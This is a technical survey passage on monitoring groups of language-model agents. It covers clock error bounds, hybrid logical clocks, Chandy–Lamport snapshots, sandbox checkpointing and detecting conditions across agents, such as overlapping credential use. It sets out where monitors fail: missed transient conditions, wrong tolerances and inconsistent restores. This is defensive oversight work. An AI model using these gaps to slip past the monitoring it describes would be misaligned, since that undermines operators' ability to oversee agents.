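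For *n* machines, Lundelius arranges them in a line and shifts them one after another in this way. Here *g* is the guaranteed closeness, and v₁ to vₙ are the corrected readings in the first run. After each shift, the machine just shifted is ahead by an extra *u* and must still be within *g* of the next machine, so v₁ + *u* ≤ v₂ + *g*, and so on down the line. In the first run, the last machine must also be within *g* of the first, so vₙ ≤ v₁ + *g*. Adding all *n* inequalities cancels the readings and leaves (*n* − 1)*u* ≤ *ng*, which is the limit. Lundelius also gives a simple algorithm that reaches this limit, in which each machine estimates how far every clock differs from its own and corrects by the average.

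The limit is half of *u* with two clocks and nearly all of *u* with 1,200. Here *n* is the number of clocks, not agents, because agents on the same machine share a clock.

Operators who need closer agreement have to reduce *u* or get the time another way, such as from a GPS receiver in each data centre. Much of *u* comes from the operating system, which may keep a packet waiting before reading the clock. According to Stanton, timestamps taken in software are accurate to 1 to 100 microseconds, and those taken in the network hardware to about 10 nanoseconds.

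### The interval rule

Suppose every clock is within ε of the true time. An event with the reading *a* then happened somewhere between *a* − ε and *a* + ε. Event A certainly came before event B only if A's latest possible time is earlier than B's earliest possible time:

*a* + ε < *b* − ε

The readings therefore have to differ by more than 2ε to prove which event came first. If ε is 5 ms and the readings for A and B are 100 and 108 ms, A happened between 95 and 105 ms and B between 103 and 113 ms. These intervals overlap, so A may have come first by as much as 18 ms, or B by as much as 2 ms. Readings of 100 and 112 ms would have proved that A came first, as would the original readings with an ε of 3 ms. If the two machines have different uncertainties, the readings have to differ by more than the sum of those uncertainties.

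Recorded messages can settle some of the undecided cases, because an event that happened before another came first, whatever the clocks read.

Unlike vector clocks, timestamps can also rule out influence through unrecorded channels, because no channel carries influence backwards in time. In the earlier example, the vectors could not rule out that C had read A's edit of the shared file before starting its search. If the interval rule places the edit after the search, the edit did not influence the search through any channel, but if it places the edit first, influence remains possible.

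All of this depends on ε being correct. An ε that is too small produces false proofs of order, while one that is too large leaves more pairs of events undecided. *Precision, Recall, and Sensitivity of Monitoring Partially Synchronous Distributed Systems* (Yingchareonthawornchai, Nguyen and colleagues, 2016) showed that a wrong ε also distorts checks on conditions that involve several agents.

### How accurate current clocks are

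*Logical Physical Clocks* (Kulkarni, Demirbas and colleagues, 2014) estimates that NTP usually keeps time to within tens of milliseconds over the public Internet, though congestion or unequal network routes occasionally cause errors of 100 ms or more. Mills and colleagues report that NTP keeps time to within a few hundred microseconds on fast local networks.

Cloud providers now do better by putting a reference clock close to each customer's machine. *Democratizing and Scaling Accurate Time for Distributed Applications* (Levinson and Ridoux, 2025) reports that on Amazon's cloud, AWS, the error bound is about 80 microseconds with NTP and about 20 with the Precision Time Protocol (PTP), which only some types of machine support. Both figures apply inside the customer's virtual machine, where an agent's software would read the clock. Two PTP readings more than about 40 microseconds apart therefore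 prove which was taken first.

The smallest published errors come from inside data centres. *Making perfectly predictable, AI-ready networking* (Bastiaan, 2026), which promotes a different timing system, reports that Google's Firefly system keeps thousands of machines within tens of nanoseconds of each other. A monitor can't simply use that figure as ε because, as Lei (2026) notes in presenting another protocol, Firefly averages the clocks of neighbouring machines, which gives no tight bound on the worst error. In earlier work at Google, Li, Dukkipati and colleagues pointed out that failures can force a system to assume a large uncertainty even if its clocks are normally precise.

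ε can't be inferred from the number of digits in a timestamp, because software can print nanoseconds from a clock that is 50 ms wrong. The monitor needs the uncertainty at the moment of the reading, ideally in the same log entry. AWS's open-source program *ClockBound* provides it by reporting the earliest and latest possible time, and whether the clock is synchronised.

Even good time services can disagree around a leap second, because some spread it over a longer period while others insert it all at once. AWS advises customers not to mix the two kinds during a leap second, but mixing them is hard to avoid when a group of agents runs on several companies' machines.

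### Waiting until the order is certain

The interval rule leaves the order of close events undecided, but a system can prevent such cases by waiting. Google's Spanner, a database that stores data in many data centres, does this. *Spanner* (Corbett, Dean and colleagues, 2012) describes the database's clock service, TrueTime, which returns the time as an interval that contains the true time. The service relies on GPS receivers and atomic clocks, which tend to fail for different reasons. Each machine checked its clock every 30 seconds and assumed a drift of up to 200 microseconds per second in between, so the uncertainty rose from about 1 ms to about 7 ms between checks.

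Spanner follows two rules when it commits a transaction, meaning a set of changes that take effect together:

1. Choose a timestamp no earlier than the latest time in the current interval.
2. Let nobody see the changes until that timestamp has certainly passed.

Suppose ε is 4 ms and the machine's clock reads 100. The true time is at most 104, so the transaction gets the timestamp 104. The machine then waits until its clock reads more than 108, when the earliest possible true time is later than 104. The wait is about 2ε, or 8 ms.

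If a second transaction starts after the first has committed, the true time is already past 104. The second machine's interval contains the true time, so its latest possible time is also past 104, and the second transaction gets a higher timestamp. This holds even if a telephone call was the only link between the transactions, so the method also solves Lamport's problem of requests that people coordinate outside the system.

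Kulkarni and colleagues consider such waits prohibitive, especially when the clocks are less accurate. Their objection is fair for a busy database, but 8 ms adds little to the time an agent's model call takes. An operator could make agents' tools wait in the same way before releasing a result that other agents can see. The tools have to wait during the run, because an investigator can't add the wait to old logs.

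### Hybrid logical clocks

If machines don't wait to allow for clock error, timestamps can put an effect before its cause. Suppose A's clock is 6 ms ahead of B's. A sends credits when its clock reads 108, and they reach B 1 ms later, when B's clock reads 103. A log sorted by timestamp shows B receiving the credits before A sends them.

The *hybrid logical clock* of Kulkarni and colleagues prevents this by combining physical time with a counter. Each agent keeps two numbers: *l*, the highest clock reading it has learned of, and *c*, which counts events while *l* stays the same. It updates them as follows:

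1. For a local event or a send, raise *l* to the machine's clock reading if that is higher, and set *c* to zero. If *l* does not rise, add one to *c*.
2. For a receipt, set *l* to the highest of three values: the old *l*, the message's *l* and the machine's clock reading. If the clock reading alone is highest, set *c* to zero. Otherwise set *c* to one more than the counter that came with the highest *l*, using the larger counter if the old *l* and the message's *l* are equal.
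3. Attach both numbers to every message.

Stamps are compared by *l* first and then by *c*.

| Event | Machine's clock | Hybrid stamp (*l*, *c*) |
|---|---|---|
| A sends credits to B | 108 | (108, 0) |
| B receives the credits | 103 | (108, 1) |
| B sends C a request | 104 | (108, 2) |
| B edits a file | 110 | (110, 0) |

The second number, *c*, keeps the first, *l*, close to real time. Kulkarni and colleagues first try a single number that rises by at least one with every event, and show that it can run increasingly far ahead of the clocks when messages circulate quickly. With two numbers, *l* only takes values that some machine's clock has shown, and *c* returns to zero when the local clock catches up.

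If one event happened before another, it has the smaller stamp, but as with Lamport's counter, a smaller stamp doesn't prove that an event happened first. Unlike that counter, *l* is within ε of the true time if every machine's clock is. It can't be more than ε too low, because it is never below the machine's own clock reading. It can't be more than ε too high, because it is a clock reading, correct to within ε, taken at this event or one that happened before it. A monitor can therefore apply the interval rule to *l* directly. The two numbers in a stamp fit into 8 bytes, however many agents there are. This makes hybrid clocks a good default for logs, and *Highly Auditable Distributed Systems* (Demirbas and Kulkarni) recommends them for auditing. An investigator who has to prove that two events were concurrent still needs vector clocks.

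Kulkarni and colleagues tested the method on Amazon's cloud with up to 16 machines that sent each other messages continuously. The counter *c* never went above 9. In one test with eight machines, the clocks were off by 9 ms on average, but *l* was once 107.9 ms ahead of a machine's own clock. Two of the clocks must therefore have disagreed by at least that much, so the average error is a poor substitute for ε.

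One machine with a fast clock can also raise *l* on every machine that receives its messages. In Kulkarni and colleagues' design, each machine ignores messages whose *l* is too far ahead of its own clock and logs them for the administrator.

### Which time a log entry contains

A log entry may carry the time of the action, the time software wrote the entry, or the time the entry reached the central collector. These times can differ by far more than any clock error. In this example, all the clocks agree perfectly. A changes a setting, and B's service reads the new setting and fails. A's software writes its entry only after the whole tool call finishes, and A's machine uploads logs once a minute.

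| Event | Action | Entry written | Arrival at collector |
|---|---|---|---|
| A changes the setting | 12:00:01 | 12:00:09 | 12:00:40 |
| B's service fails | 12:00:04 | 12:00:04 | 12:00:05 |

A's change comes before the failure when the log is sorted by the time of each action. Sorting by either of the other times puts the failure first, so A appears to be responding to a problem it had caused.

The time of the action is the right one for reconstructing events, but the time of arrival is also useful. All arrival times come from the collector's clock, so they can be compared without allowing for differences between machines. They also give the latest possible time for each action, which helps when an agent's machine had a bad clock. A log should therefore keep all three times and label them.

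AWS can now stamp every incoming packet in the network hardware, before the operating system handles it (*Amazon Time Sync Service now supports Nanosecond Hardware Packet Timestamps*, 2025). The stamp is excellent evidence of when a message reached the machine, but not of when the agent read it. If the agent had just begun a 40-second model call, the message may have entered its context 40 seconds after the stamp.

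Long actions also need two timestamps, one for the start and one for the finish. If A's tool call ran from 12:00:01 to 12:00:09 and changed a file at some unknown point in between, the interval for the change is eight seconds plus the clock error. A more accurate clock would hardly narrow it. The interval rule still works. A's change came before B's action if A's finish time plus ε is earlier than B's start time minus ε.

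### When milliseconds matter

Milliseconds matter when agents' tools compete for a resource, such as a file they both write to or the last credits in a shared budget. They also matter when an investigator matches an agent's log to the records of a busy firewall, which may list hundreds of connections in one second. Clocks can help here, but if a shared store handles writes one at a time, its version numbers show the order of those writes with certainty.

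Accuracy to about a second is usually enough for questions about what an agent knew or decided, because model calls last for seconds or minutes. Such questions include whether a warning reached an agent before it began the call that led to a deletion, or whether it used an expired credential. Ordinary NTP is accurate enough to answer them if the log records the right kind of time.

Timestamps accurate to within a minute are often enough to reconstruct the course of an incident over hours or days. At that scale, clock drift matters much less than unrecorded time zones and logs that arrived late. If a timestamp is missing and an investigator has to estimate it from the entries before and after it, the range of possible times is at least as wide as the gap between those entries.

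## Can a monitor record the state of all agents at one moment?

While the agents keep working, a monitor can't record all their states at exactly one moment, but it can record a *snapshot*, a consistent cut that includes the agents' local states and the messages in transit. The standard algorithm, which Chandy and Lamport published in 1985, needs no clocks.

### The Chandy–Lamport algorithm

The algorithm adds one kind of message, the *marker*, which separates the messages an agent sent before recording its state from those it sent afterwards. Markers have no effect on the agents' task. A channel here runs in one direction only, so two agents that can message each other have two channels between them. Any agent can start a snapshot, and all agents follow three rules:

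1. To record its state, an agent saves its local state and then sends a marker on every outgoing channel before it sends anything else there.
2. If an agent receives a marker and has not yet recorded its state, it does so at once and records the channel that delivered the marker as empty.
3. If it has already recorded its state, it records that channel as containing every message that arrived there after the recording and before the marker.

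An agent is finished when it has received a marker on every incoming channel. It then sends its records to the monitor.

The algorithm assumes that no agent fails during the snapshot, and that the messages on each channel all arrive eventually, in the order they were sent. Markers must also be able to reach every agent through a chain of channels from an agent that started the snapshot. The algorithm works in an asynchronous system, where messages may take any length of time to arrive, so the monitor can't know in advance how long the snapshot will take.

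Kshemkalyani and Singhal (2008) point out in *Global State and Snapshot Recording Algorithms* that the recording takes one marker per channel. For 1,200 agents, that is about 1.4 million markers if they can all message each other directly, but 2,400 if they communicate only through one coordinator.

### A snapshot of the 100 credits

In the earlier example, A holds 50 credits, B holds 30 and C holds 20. A sends 20 to B, and B starts a snapshot while the credits are in transit.

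| Step | What the agents record |
|---|---|
| B starts the snapshot and sends markers to A and C | B's balance: 30 |
| B's marker reaches A, which sends markers to B and C | A's balance: 30; channel from B to A: empty |
| B's marker reaches C, which sends markers to A and B | C's balance: 20; channel from B to C: empty |
| The 20 credits reach B, and then A's marker does | Channel from A to B: 20 credits |
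| The remaining markers arrive | The other three channels: empty |

The recorded balances and the credits in transit add up to 30 + 30 + 20 + 20 = 100. B now has 50 credits, but its recorded balance is still 30, so the snapshot counts the credits in transit only once.

If B's marker had reached A before A sent the credits, A would have recorded 50 and sent its own marker ahead of the credits. B would then have recorded the channel from A as empty, and the total would have been 50 + 30 + 20 = 100. The wrong total of 120 could arise only if A recorded its balance before sending the credits and B recorded its balance after receiving them. The algorithm prevents this because A's marker reaches B before those credits do, and B must record its balance by the time the marker arrives.

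### The recorded state may never have occurred

Suppose instead that A starts the snapshot, records 50 and then sends 20 credits to B. A moment later C sends 10 credits to B, then receives A's marker and records 10. B receives A's marker before any credits, so it records 30. It later records C's 10 credits as in transit. The snapshot shows balances of 50, 30 and 10, with 10 credits in transit. These add up to 100, but the agents were never in that state, because A had already sent its 20 credits when C sent its 10.

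Chandy and Lamport's main theorem is that the state recorded by such a snapshot could have been reached from the state in which the snapshot began, and that the state in which the snapshot ended could have been reached from the recorded one.

To prove this, we call an event *early* if its agent recorded its state after the event, and *late* otherwise. In the example, A's transfer is late and C's is early, although A's came first. Whenever a late event comes immediately before an early one, we can swap them. They must belong to different agents, because all of an agent's early events come before its late ones. The late event also can't be the sending of a message that the early event receives. The sender's marker would have arrived before that message, so the receiver would have recorded its state before receiving the message, making the receipt late.

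So neither event can have affected the other, and swapping them gives another possible run with the same final state. Repeated swaps put all the early events before all the late ones, and the state between the two groups is the recorded one. In the example, one swap is enough, and it puts C's transfer before A's.

### What a snapshot can prove

A *stable property* is a condition that, once true, stays true, such as a deadlock that nothing will break. If a stable property holds when the snapshot begins, it also holds in the recorded state, because the system could have reached the recorded state from the starting one. If it holds in the recorded state, it also holds when the snapshot ends, because the system could have reached the ending state from the recorded one.

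If a monitor finds a deadlock in a snapshot, the agents are therefore still deadlocked. If it finds none, there was no deadlock when the snapshot began, but one may have formed since, so the monitor has to keep taking snapshots.

Operators can make many questions stable by rewording them. The answer to "Are all agents idle?" may change within a minute, but once the answer to "Have all agents finished round 3?" is yes, it stays yes even after round 4 begins.

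Even an outdated snapshot gives a lower bound on a total that never falls, as Mattern notes in *Efficient Algorithms for Distributed Snapshots and Global Virtual Time Approximation* (1993). If a snapshot shows that the agents have spent $1,050 between them, they have exceeded a limit of $1,000. If it shows $950, they may have exceeded the limit since.

None of this works for conditions that can become false again. In the last example, the snapshot shows A with 50 credits and C with 10, although they never had those amounts at the same time. A condition can also become true and then false again between two snapshots, so neither shows it.

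Two overlapping snapshots may not fit on one timeline. For example, one may include A's transfer but not C's, while the other includes C's but not A's. *Complete CALM* (2026) shows that both snapshots can be valid, and that agents have to coordinate for all snapshots to fit into a single agreed order. A monitor can avoid the problem by finishing one snapshot before starting the next.

### When messages arrive out of order

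The algorithm can fail if a message overtakes a marker. Suppose A records 50, sends its marker to B and then sends B 20 credits, which arrive before the marker. B's balance rises to 50, and B records 50 when the marker arrives. With C's 20, the recorded total is again 120.

Lai and Yang (1987), in *On Distributed Snapshots*, solved this by replacing markers with a label on every message. All agents start out white, and an agent turns red when it records its state. Each message is labelled with the colour its sender had when sending it. A white agent must record its state before it receives a red message. In the example, the credits arrive in a red message, so B records its balance of 30 before adding them.

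Without markers, though, an agent can't tell when it has received the last white message. Lai and Yang therefore have each agent save a list of every message it has sent and received, and whoever assembles the snapshot compares the lists to find the messages in transit. The lists can become long, although agents can start new ones after each snapshot. Keeping them adds little overhead for language-model agents, since an operator will usually want to log the messages anyway.

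Mattern's method doesn't need the lists. The messages in transit are exactly the white ones that red agents receive, so each red agent sends the monitor a copy of every white message it receives. Each agent also reports how many messages it has sent minus how many it has received. In the first snapshot of the credits, A reports 1 and the others report 0, so the monitor waits for one copy.

Agents can also hold back messages. In Hélary's method, as Mattern describes it, an agent that has recorded its state sends nothing to another agent until it knows that the other has recorded too. Mattern cites Taylor's proof that if messages can arrive out of order, a snapshot algorithm must either delay the agents' work, as Hélary's method does, or attach information to their messages.

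The monitor doesn't need a consistent cut to detect some stable properties. Lai and Yang prove this for deadlock and for the termination of a whole group. Suppose that every agent in a set is idle when it records its state, and that only a message from another agent in the set can wake it. If the number of messages sent equals the number received on every channel between these agents, the set is deadlocked, even if the agents recorded their states at unrelated times.

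To see why, suppose some agents woke up after recording their states, and consider the first to do so. Another agent in the set must have sent the message that woke it. If the sender sent that message after recording its own state, the sender had woken earlier, which is a contradiction. If the sender sent it before recording, the receiver's count is one message short. The counts can then match only if the receiver had already counted a different message that the sender sent after recording, which again means the sender had woken earlier.

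In Babaoğlu and Marzullo's example, a monitor that asked only about unanswered requests reported a false deadlock among three servers. Message counts would have exposed the error.

### When an agent crashes during the snapshot

If C crashes before sending its markers, A and B wait for them indefinitely. The monitor gets no state for C, and it can't tell whether C has crashed or is just slow.

Koo and Toueg, in *Checkpointing and Rollback-Recovery for Distributed Systems* (1986), describe a method that survives crashes. A *checkpoint* is a saved state from which an agent can restart, and the method creates a consistent set of them in two stages:

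1. One agent saves a tentative checkpoint and asks the others to do the same. The request spreads only to agents whose messages make a new checkpoint necessary.
2. If all of them succeed, the first agent tells them to make their checkpoints permanent and delete the old ones. If any of them refuses or crashes, it tells them to discard the new checkpoints, so the previous set survives.

Each agent needs room for two checkpoints. If it overwrote the old one immediately and another agent then crashed, there might be no consistent set left.

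Between saving its checkpoint and learning the decision, an agent must not send any ordinary messages. If the agent that started the process crashes during this time, the others may have to wait until it restarts. Koo and Toueg also assume that every agent eventually learns of every crash, which nobody can guarantee in an asynchronous system. An operator could use a time limit instead. If the operator wrongly gives up on a slow participant, only a set of checkpoints is lost.

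Letting each agent save checkpoints independently is simpler, but the latest ones may then be inconsistent. If B's checkpoint shows a message as received but A's doesn't show it as sent, B has to go back to an older checkpoint. That checkpoint may have been saved before B sent a message that A's checkpoint shows as received, in which case A has to go back too. Koo and Toueg show that this *domino effect* can force both agents back to the beginning.

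### Recording a language-model agent

Besides an agent's context, pending tool calls and list of sub-agents, a snapshot may have to include the agent's *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment with its own files and running programs. Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) explain in *DeltaBox* that a checkpoint has to capture the files and the programs' memory together. If an operator restores only the files, a running program may still rely on file contents that are no longer on the disk.

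A snapshot should also include sub-agents. The checkpoints in *Agent libOS* (2026) cover an agent and everything below it, including messages and pending model actions, but not the state of outside providers.

A shared file is harder to include because markers don't pass through it. *Safe to Resume?* allows a filesystem to count as a process, which suggests a solution. The software that manages the file could then record the file's state and exchange markers with the agents, keeping the markers in order with the agents' reads and writes. Otherwise, the snapshot may include what an agent learned from the file but not the write that put it there.

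#### Long model calls

The software that runs an agent should handle the markers, so that the snapshot doesn't depend on what the model writes. It can record the agent even during a model call by saving the context as it was when the call began and listing the call as pending. Messages that arrived before the marker but are still unread in the mailbox count as in transit.

An agent's state is harder to record while a tool is running, because the tool may be halfway through changing several files. *TenonAgent* (2026) therefore saves the state only between actions, once every process started by the last action has ended and its outcome is on record. If later actions depend on a background server, it keeps the sandbox running instead.

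An agent can safely wait until its current step ends to record its state, provided it doesn't process any message that followed the marker in the meantime. Sridhar and Sivilotti propose a variant of the algorithm that allows such delays in *Lazy Snapshots*. But the delays can add up. If markers have to pass through ten agents in a row and each finishes a 40-second call first, the snapshot takes almost seven minutes. If the markers can reach every agent directly, it takes about as long as the longest remaining step.

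Saving the state also takes time, during which the state must not change. In a database, this means that no transaction can commit until the save finishes (*Asynchronous Checkpoint for Eventually Consistent Databases*, 2025). An agent's sandbox, by contrast, is often idle while the model generates its next action.

DeltaBox takes its checkpoints during that time. In Dong and colleagues' tests on coding tasks, its checkpoints took 10.83 ms of work, and the agent never had to wait for them. A self-hosted version of E2B, a commercial sandbox, had to pause its virtual machine for each checkpoint, and the whole checkpoint took 1,072 ms. These figures are for a single sandbox and don't include any coordination between agents.

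#### Effects outside the group

A snapshot may show a payment as pending although the bank has already made it. Restoring the agents from that snapshot can't reverse the payment, and the agent that ordered it may order it again. *ACRFence* (2026) identifies this as a case of the classic *output commit problem*.

Conventional systems handle this problem by recognising repeated requests. *ACRFence* notes that this relies on a restarted program behaving exactly as before, but a restarted language model may produce a different tool call. The bank could then treat the second request as a new payment. An operator should therefore compare the pending calls in the snapshot with the bank's records before restoring anything.

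### What current frameworks save

Developers usually build agents with a software framework, and many frameworks save checkpoints so that work can resume after an interruption. *Safe to Resume?* examines 12 such systems and describes five in detail.

| System | What a checkpoint contains | When the system saves it |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Messages, intermediate results and pending tasks | After each round of steps |
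| CrewAI | Task progress, outputs and agents' memory | After each task, by default |
| Hermes | Project files | Before file changes and commands it recognises as destructive |
| Cline | Project files, linked to a point in the task history | After file changes and terminal commands |
| E2B | The sandbox's files, memory and running processes | When the developer's program requests it |

Some of these systems can restore part of the state without the rest. For example, Cline lets users restore the files while keeping the current task history. The history may then show that a file passed a check, although the file on disk is an older, unchecked version. This is an inconsistent cut within a single agent's work, because it includes the check but not the edits that came before it.

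A framework that runs agents in rounds can save a consistent cut quite easily. According to Microsoft's documentation, its agent workflows save a checkpoint at the end of each round, when every component has finished. The checkpoint includes the components' states, shared state, pending requests and the messages waiting for the next round. But the slowest component delays the checkpoint. By default the workflow runs in memory, so a crash erases its state. Microsoft (2026) also describes a *durable* version, which saves progress after each step and can run components on different machines.

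Such a checkpoint covers only one workflow. If A and B run in separate workflows that exchange messages, their latest checkpoints may not form a consistent cut, which can lead to the domino effect.

A checkpoint also doesn't reliably show how many times an action took place. In *Resume Means Resume*, Khan (2026) tested how five frameworks resume interrupted work, mostly with scripted programs in place of language models. After Khan forcibly killed the process, LangGraph repeated work it had already recorded as complete. CrewAI also repeated completed steps, contrary to its documentation. When two machines resumed at the same time from the same saved approval request, both carried out the approved action in all ten trials.

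Khan's paper is a single-author preprint, and he has not yet released the test code. Still, the results are a good reason for a monitor to count actions from the log of tool calls rather than from checkpoints.

### Snapshots from synchronised logs

*Stateful Monitoring and Responsible Deployment of AI Agents* (Biswas, 2025) proposes a monitor that builds snapshots from logs, without markers. Each agent has a log manager that records the messages the agent sends and receives and every change in the agent's status, such as from "executing" to "suspended". If the clocks agree, the snapshot for time *t* consists of all the logs up to *t*. The monitor reads the top agent's log to find the sub-agents that agent called, then does the same for each of them. It can therefore find sub-agents nobody had listed in advance, as long as the logs survive.

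Real clocks differ, so Biswas would read a parent agent's log up to *t* and its sub-agents' logs up to *t* plus the clock difference. This catches reports that a sub-agent with a fast clock sent to its parent before *t*. But it can also record a sub-agent receiving an order that its parent has not yet sent in the snapshot. Suppose the allowance for clock difference is 5 ms and the clocks happen to agree. If the parent sends an order to suspend work 1 ms after *t* and the sub-agent receives it 1 ms later, the snapshot includes the receipt but not the sending, so the cut is inconsistent. The monitor can repair it by finding each receipt without a matching send and removing it, along with everything the receiving agent did afterwards, until no such receipts remain.

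Biswas says that snapshots can show whether several agents have reached certain states, or how often an agent had been suspended by time *t*. They can't guarantee an answer to "What was the state of A when B was in state y?", because there may be no snapshot of B in that state. Questions about whether an agent has reached a state also need careful wording. An agent in his design can be suspended and resume several times, so "A has been suspended" is stable (once true, it stays true), but "A is suspended" is not.

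Biswas reports no implementation or experiment. The design is a reasonable sketch for a hierarchy of agents with good logs, but there is no evidence yet of how well it works when agents are slow or crash.

### Pausing every agent

A monitor that needs the agents' actual current state has to stop them. It tells the software running each agent to pause after the current step, then waits for every confirmation. The agents' message counts show how many messages are still in transit, and the monitor waits for those to reach the mailboxes. All the agents are stopped from the last confirmation until the monitor lets one resume, so the states it reads during that time existed at the same moment. It can then check conditions that a snapshot can't determine, such as whether two agents currently have permission to write to the same file.

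Pausing a large group of agents wastes a lot of time. If one of 1,200 agents is running a ten-minute test, the other 1,199 may each wait up to ten minutes, which adds up to about 200 hours of lost work. A crashed agent never confirms that it has paused, so a pause can get stuck just as a snapshot can. The outside world also keeps changing during the pause, so logins may expire and a payment that an agent ordered beforehand may still go through.

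Snapshots are therefore better for routine checks, and they can confirm a deadlock or an exceeded spending limit. Pausing the agents is worthwhile when an operator is about to do something that depends on their present state, such as replacing a database they all use.

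## Can a monitor tell whether a condition held across several agents?

An operator may want to know whether A and B ever held the production credential, the password to a live system, at the same time. Snapshots can't settle this, because the overlap is not a stable property and may begin and end between snapshots. Instead, the monitor has to work out from the agents' logs which states the group could have passed through.

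### Possibly and definitely

Suppose agents A and B each take the credential and later release it, and they exchange no messages. Each agent's history has three points: before taking the credential, while holding it, and after releasing it. A cut contains one point from each agent's history, so there are nine cuts, all consistent.

| | B before | B holding | B after |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A before** | start of the run | | |
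| **A holding** | | both hold it | |
| **A after** | | | end of the run |

Each event of A moves the group one cell down, and each event of B moves it one cell to the right. Every possible order of the four events is therefore one of six paths from the top left to the bottom right. Four paths go through the middle cell, and the other two avoid it because one agent releases the credential before the other takes it.

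Consistent cuts connected in this way form a *lattice*. Cooper and Marzullo (1991) used it in *Consistent Detection of Global Predicates* to define two answers to questions about a past condition:

- The condition *possibly* held if at least one path passes through a cut in which it is true.
- The condition *definitely* held if every path does.

In the example, A and B possibly, but not definitely, held the credential at the same time. They held it together in four of the six possible orders, but the logs give no reason to think that the six orders are equally probable, so we can't conclude that the probability is four in six.

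Messages between the agents can show whether they held the credential at the same time. If A messages B after releasing the credential, and B takes it only after receiving that message, no consistent cut shows both agents holding it. "Possibly" then fails, so they never overlapped. If instead each agent messages the other after taking the credential, and releases it only after receiving the other's message, neither can release it before the other has taken it. Every path then includes an overlap, so the overlap is definite.

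If the logs are accurate, discovering an unrecorded channel cannot change either of these conclusions, because the links it adds can only remove paths. An overlap that is possible but not definite may turn out to be definite or impossible.

A monitor should usually raise an alarm as soon as "possibly" holds for a forbidden condition, but it should wait for "definitely" when the condition is a required one, such as all the reviewers being ready at once. An alarm about an overlap that did not happen in this run may still be useful, because if nothing in the logs rules out the overlap, it may happen the next time the agents do the same work. *Monitoring Partially Synchronous Distributed Systems using SMT Solvers* (Tekken Valapil, Yingchareonthawornchai and colleagues, 2017) uses the term *latent bug* for an error that appears in some of the possible orders of events but not in others.

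### The number of cuts

An agent with *m* events has *m* + 1 points in its history, so *n* agents with *m* events each have up to (*m* + 1)ⁿ cuts. Two agents with 100 events each have at most 10,201 cuts, which a computer can check almost instantly. Ten such agents have up to 101¹⁰, or about 1.1 × 10²⁰, which would take about 3,500 years to check at a billion cuts per second. Messages make many of these cuts inconsistent, but they rule out fewer when agents work mostly on their own and send few messages.

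Chase and Garg proved in *Detection of Global Predicates* (1998) that deciding whether an arbitrary condition possibly held across several agents is NP-complete. No known method solves every problem of this kind in time that grows only polynomially with the problem's size, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

Suppose each of *n* agents switches one setting from "off" to "on", and they exchange no messages. Every combination of settings is then a consistent cut, so finding a cut that satisfies a given formula means finding settings that make the formula true. Deciding whether such settings exist for an arbitrary logical formula is an NP-complete problem.

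Tekken Valapil and colleagues point out that synchronised clocks don't remove this worst case, because all the agents may change their settings too close together for the clocks to order the changes. For arbitrary conditions, a monitor therefore can't be accurate and fast without disturbing the agents.

### Conditions that split into local parts

Many useful conditions are much easier to check. *Detection of Weak Unstable Predicates in Distributed Programs* (Garg and Waldecker, 1994) gave a fast method for *conjunctions*, which are local conditions joined by "and". For example, "A holds the credential and B holds the credential" is a conjunction because each agent can check its own half. A condition on a total, such as "the balances add up to less than 100", is not a conjunction, since no agent can check any part of it alone.

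Applied to periods of holding the credential, the method works as follows:

1. Each agent reports every period in which it held the credential, with the vector clocks of the events that began and ended it.
2. The monitor puts each agent's periods in a queue, oldest first, and compares the periods at the front of the queues.
3. If the end of one period happened before the start of another, the monitor discards the earlier period.
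4. If no front period ended before another began, the agents possibly held the credential together. If a queue runs out first, they did not.

Suppose A and B each held the credential twice. A messaged B after A's first period ended, and B then began its first period. The monitor discards A's first period and compares A's second with B's first. If no chain of messages leads from the end of either period to the start of the other, the two periods may have overlapped.

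Discarding a period is safe because it ended before the other agent's current period began, and so before all of that agent's later ones. When the search succeeds, the monitor can construct a cut that proves the overlap was possible. The cut is consistent because it contains the start of every front period and everything that happened before those starts. It contains none of the releases that ended these periods, so every agent in it still holds the credential.

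If ten agents have 100 events each, every agent has at most 50 holding periods, and the method makes fewer than 5,000 comparisons instead of checking 10²⁰ cuts. To find out whether the holding periods of *any* two agents overlapped, the monitor can run the method on each of the 45 pairs.

In principle, a monitor can check any condition this way, because any condition can be written as a list of conjunctions joined by "or". But if the condition is, for example, that the agents' balances add up to the wrong total, the list may contain every combination of balances that does so, and the search again becomes too long.

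### What clocks add

If every clock is known to be within ε of the true time, two events could have been simultaneous only if their clock readings differ by at most 2ε. The monitor can therefore also rule out any cut with two points whose readings differ by more than this *tolerance*.

Tekken Valapil and colleagues give an example with two processes that take turns using a resource. By their own clocks, the first uses it from 45 to 50 and the second from 55 to 60. They may have used it at the same time if the tolerance is above 5, but not if it is below 5. But if the first process hands over a token in a message sent at 51 and received at 54, their uses can't have overlapped, whatever the tolerance.

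Clocks can also make the search much shorter. Yingchareonthawornchai and colleagues cite Stoller's result that when events are further apart than the clock uncertainty, the worst-case search time grows only in proportion to the number of events per process, although it still grows exponentially with the number of processes.

For conditions that aren't conjunctions, Tekken Valapil and colleagues use an *SMT solver*, a program that looks for values that satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic constraints. Whenever a process changes a value, it reports the old value and the hybrid timestamps at which that value began and ended. The recipient of each message reports when the message was sent and received. The monitor turns these reports into constraints, and the solver either finds a consistent cut in which the condition holds, such as two processes holding the token, or proves that none exists.

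Their tests covered artificial programs and a program with a subtle timing bug in its access to a shared resource. The time the solver needed depended on how often processes communicated, how long messages took and how far the clocks differed. The method reports all possible errors and only those, as long as the solver finishes and the constraints, including the tolerance, are true. In the example with the two processes, a monitor that assumes a tolerance of 8 when it is really 3 raises a false alarm, while one that assumes 3 when it is really 8 misses a possible overlap.

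### How often a wrong tolerance matters

Yingchareonthawornchai and colleagues measured the effect of such errors with a mathematical model and simulations. In their model, each of *n* processes has a local condition that becomes true in any given millisecond with probability β, independently of the others. The monitor looks for cuts in which all the local conditions are true.

They first considered a monitor that ignores clocks and uses only happened-before. If the real tolerance is *t* milliseconds and each condition is true for only a millisecond at a time, the probability that a cut it reports was really possible is

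[1 − (1 − β)ᵗ]ⁿ⁻¹

When one process's condition is true, the chance that another process's condition is not true within *t* milliseconds of that moment is (1 − β)ᵗ, so the chance that it is true is 1 − (1 − β)ᵗ. This has to happen for all *n* − 1 other processes. If conditions stay true for ℓ milliseconds, *t* becomes *t* + ℓ − 1, so longer-lasting conditions cause fewer false alarms.

The simulations agreed closely with the formula. With a tolerance of 200 ms, they gave these results:

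| Processes | β | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1% | 43.71% |
| 20 | 1% | 93.51% |
| 20 | 3% | 4.68% |
| 20 | 5% | 0.08% |

The frequency and delay of messages changed how many alarms there were, but not the share that were false.

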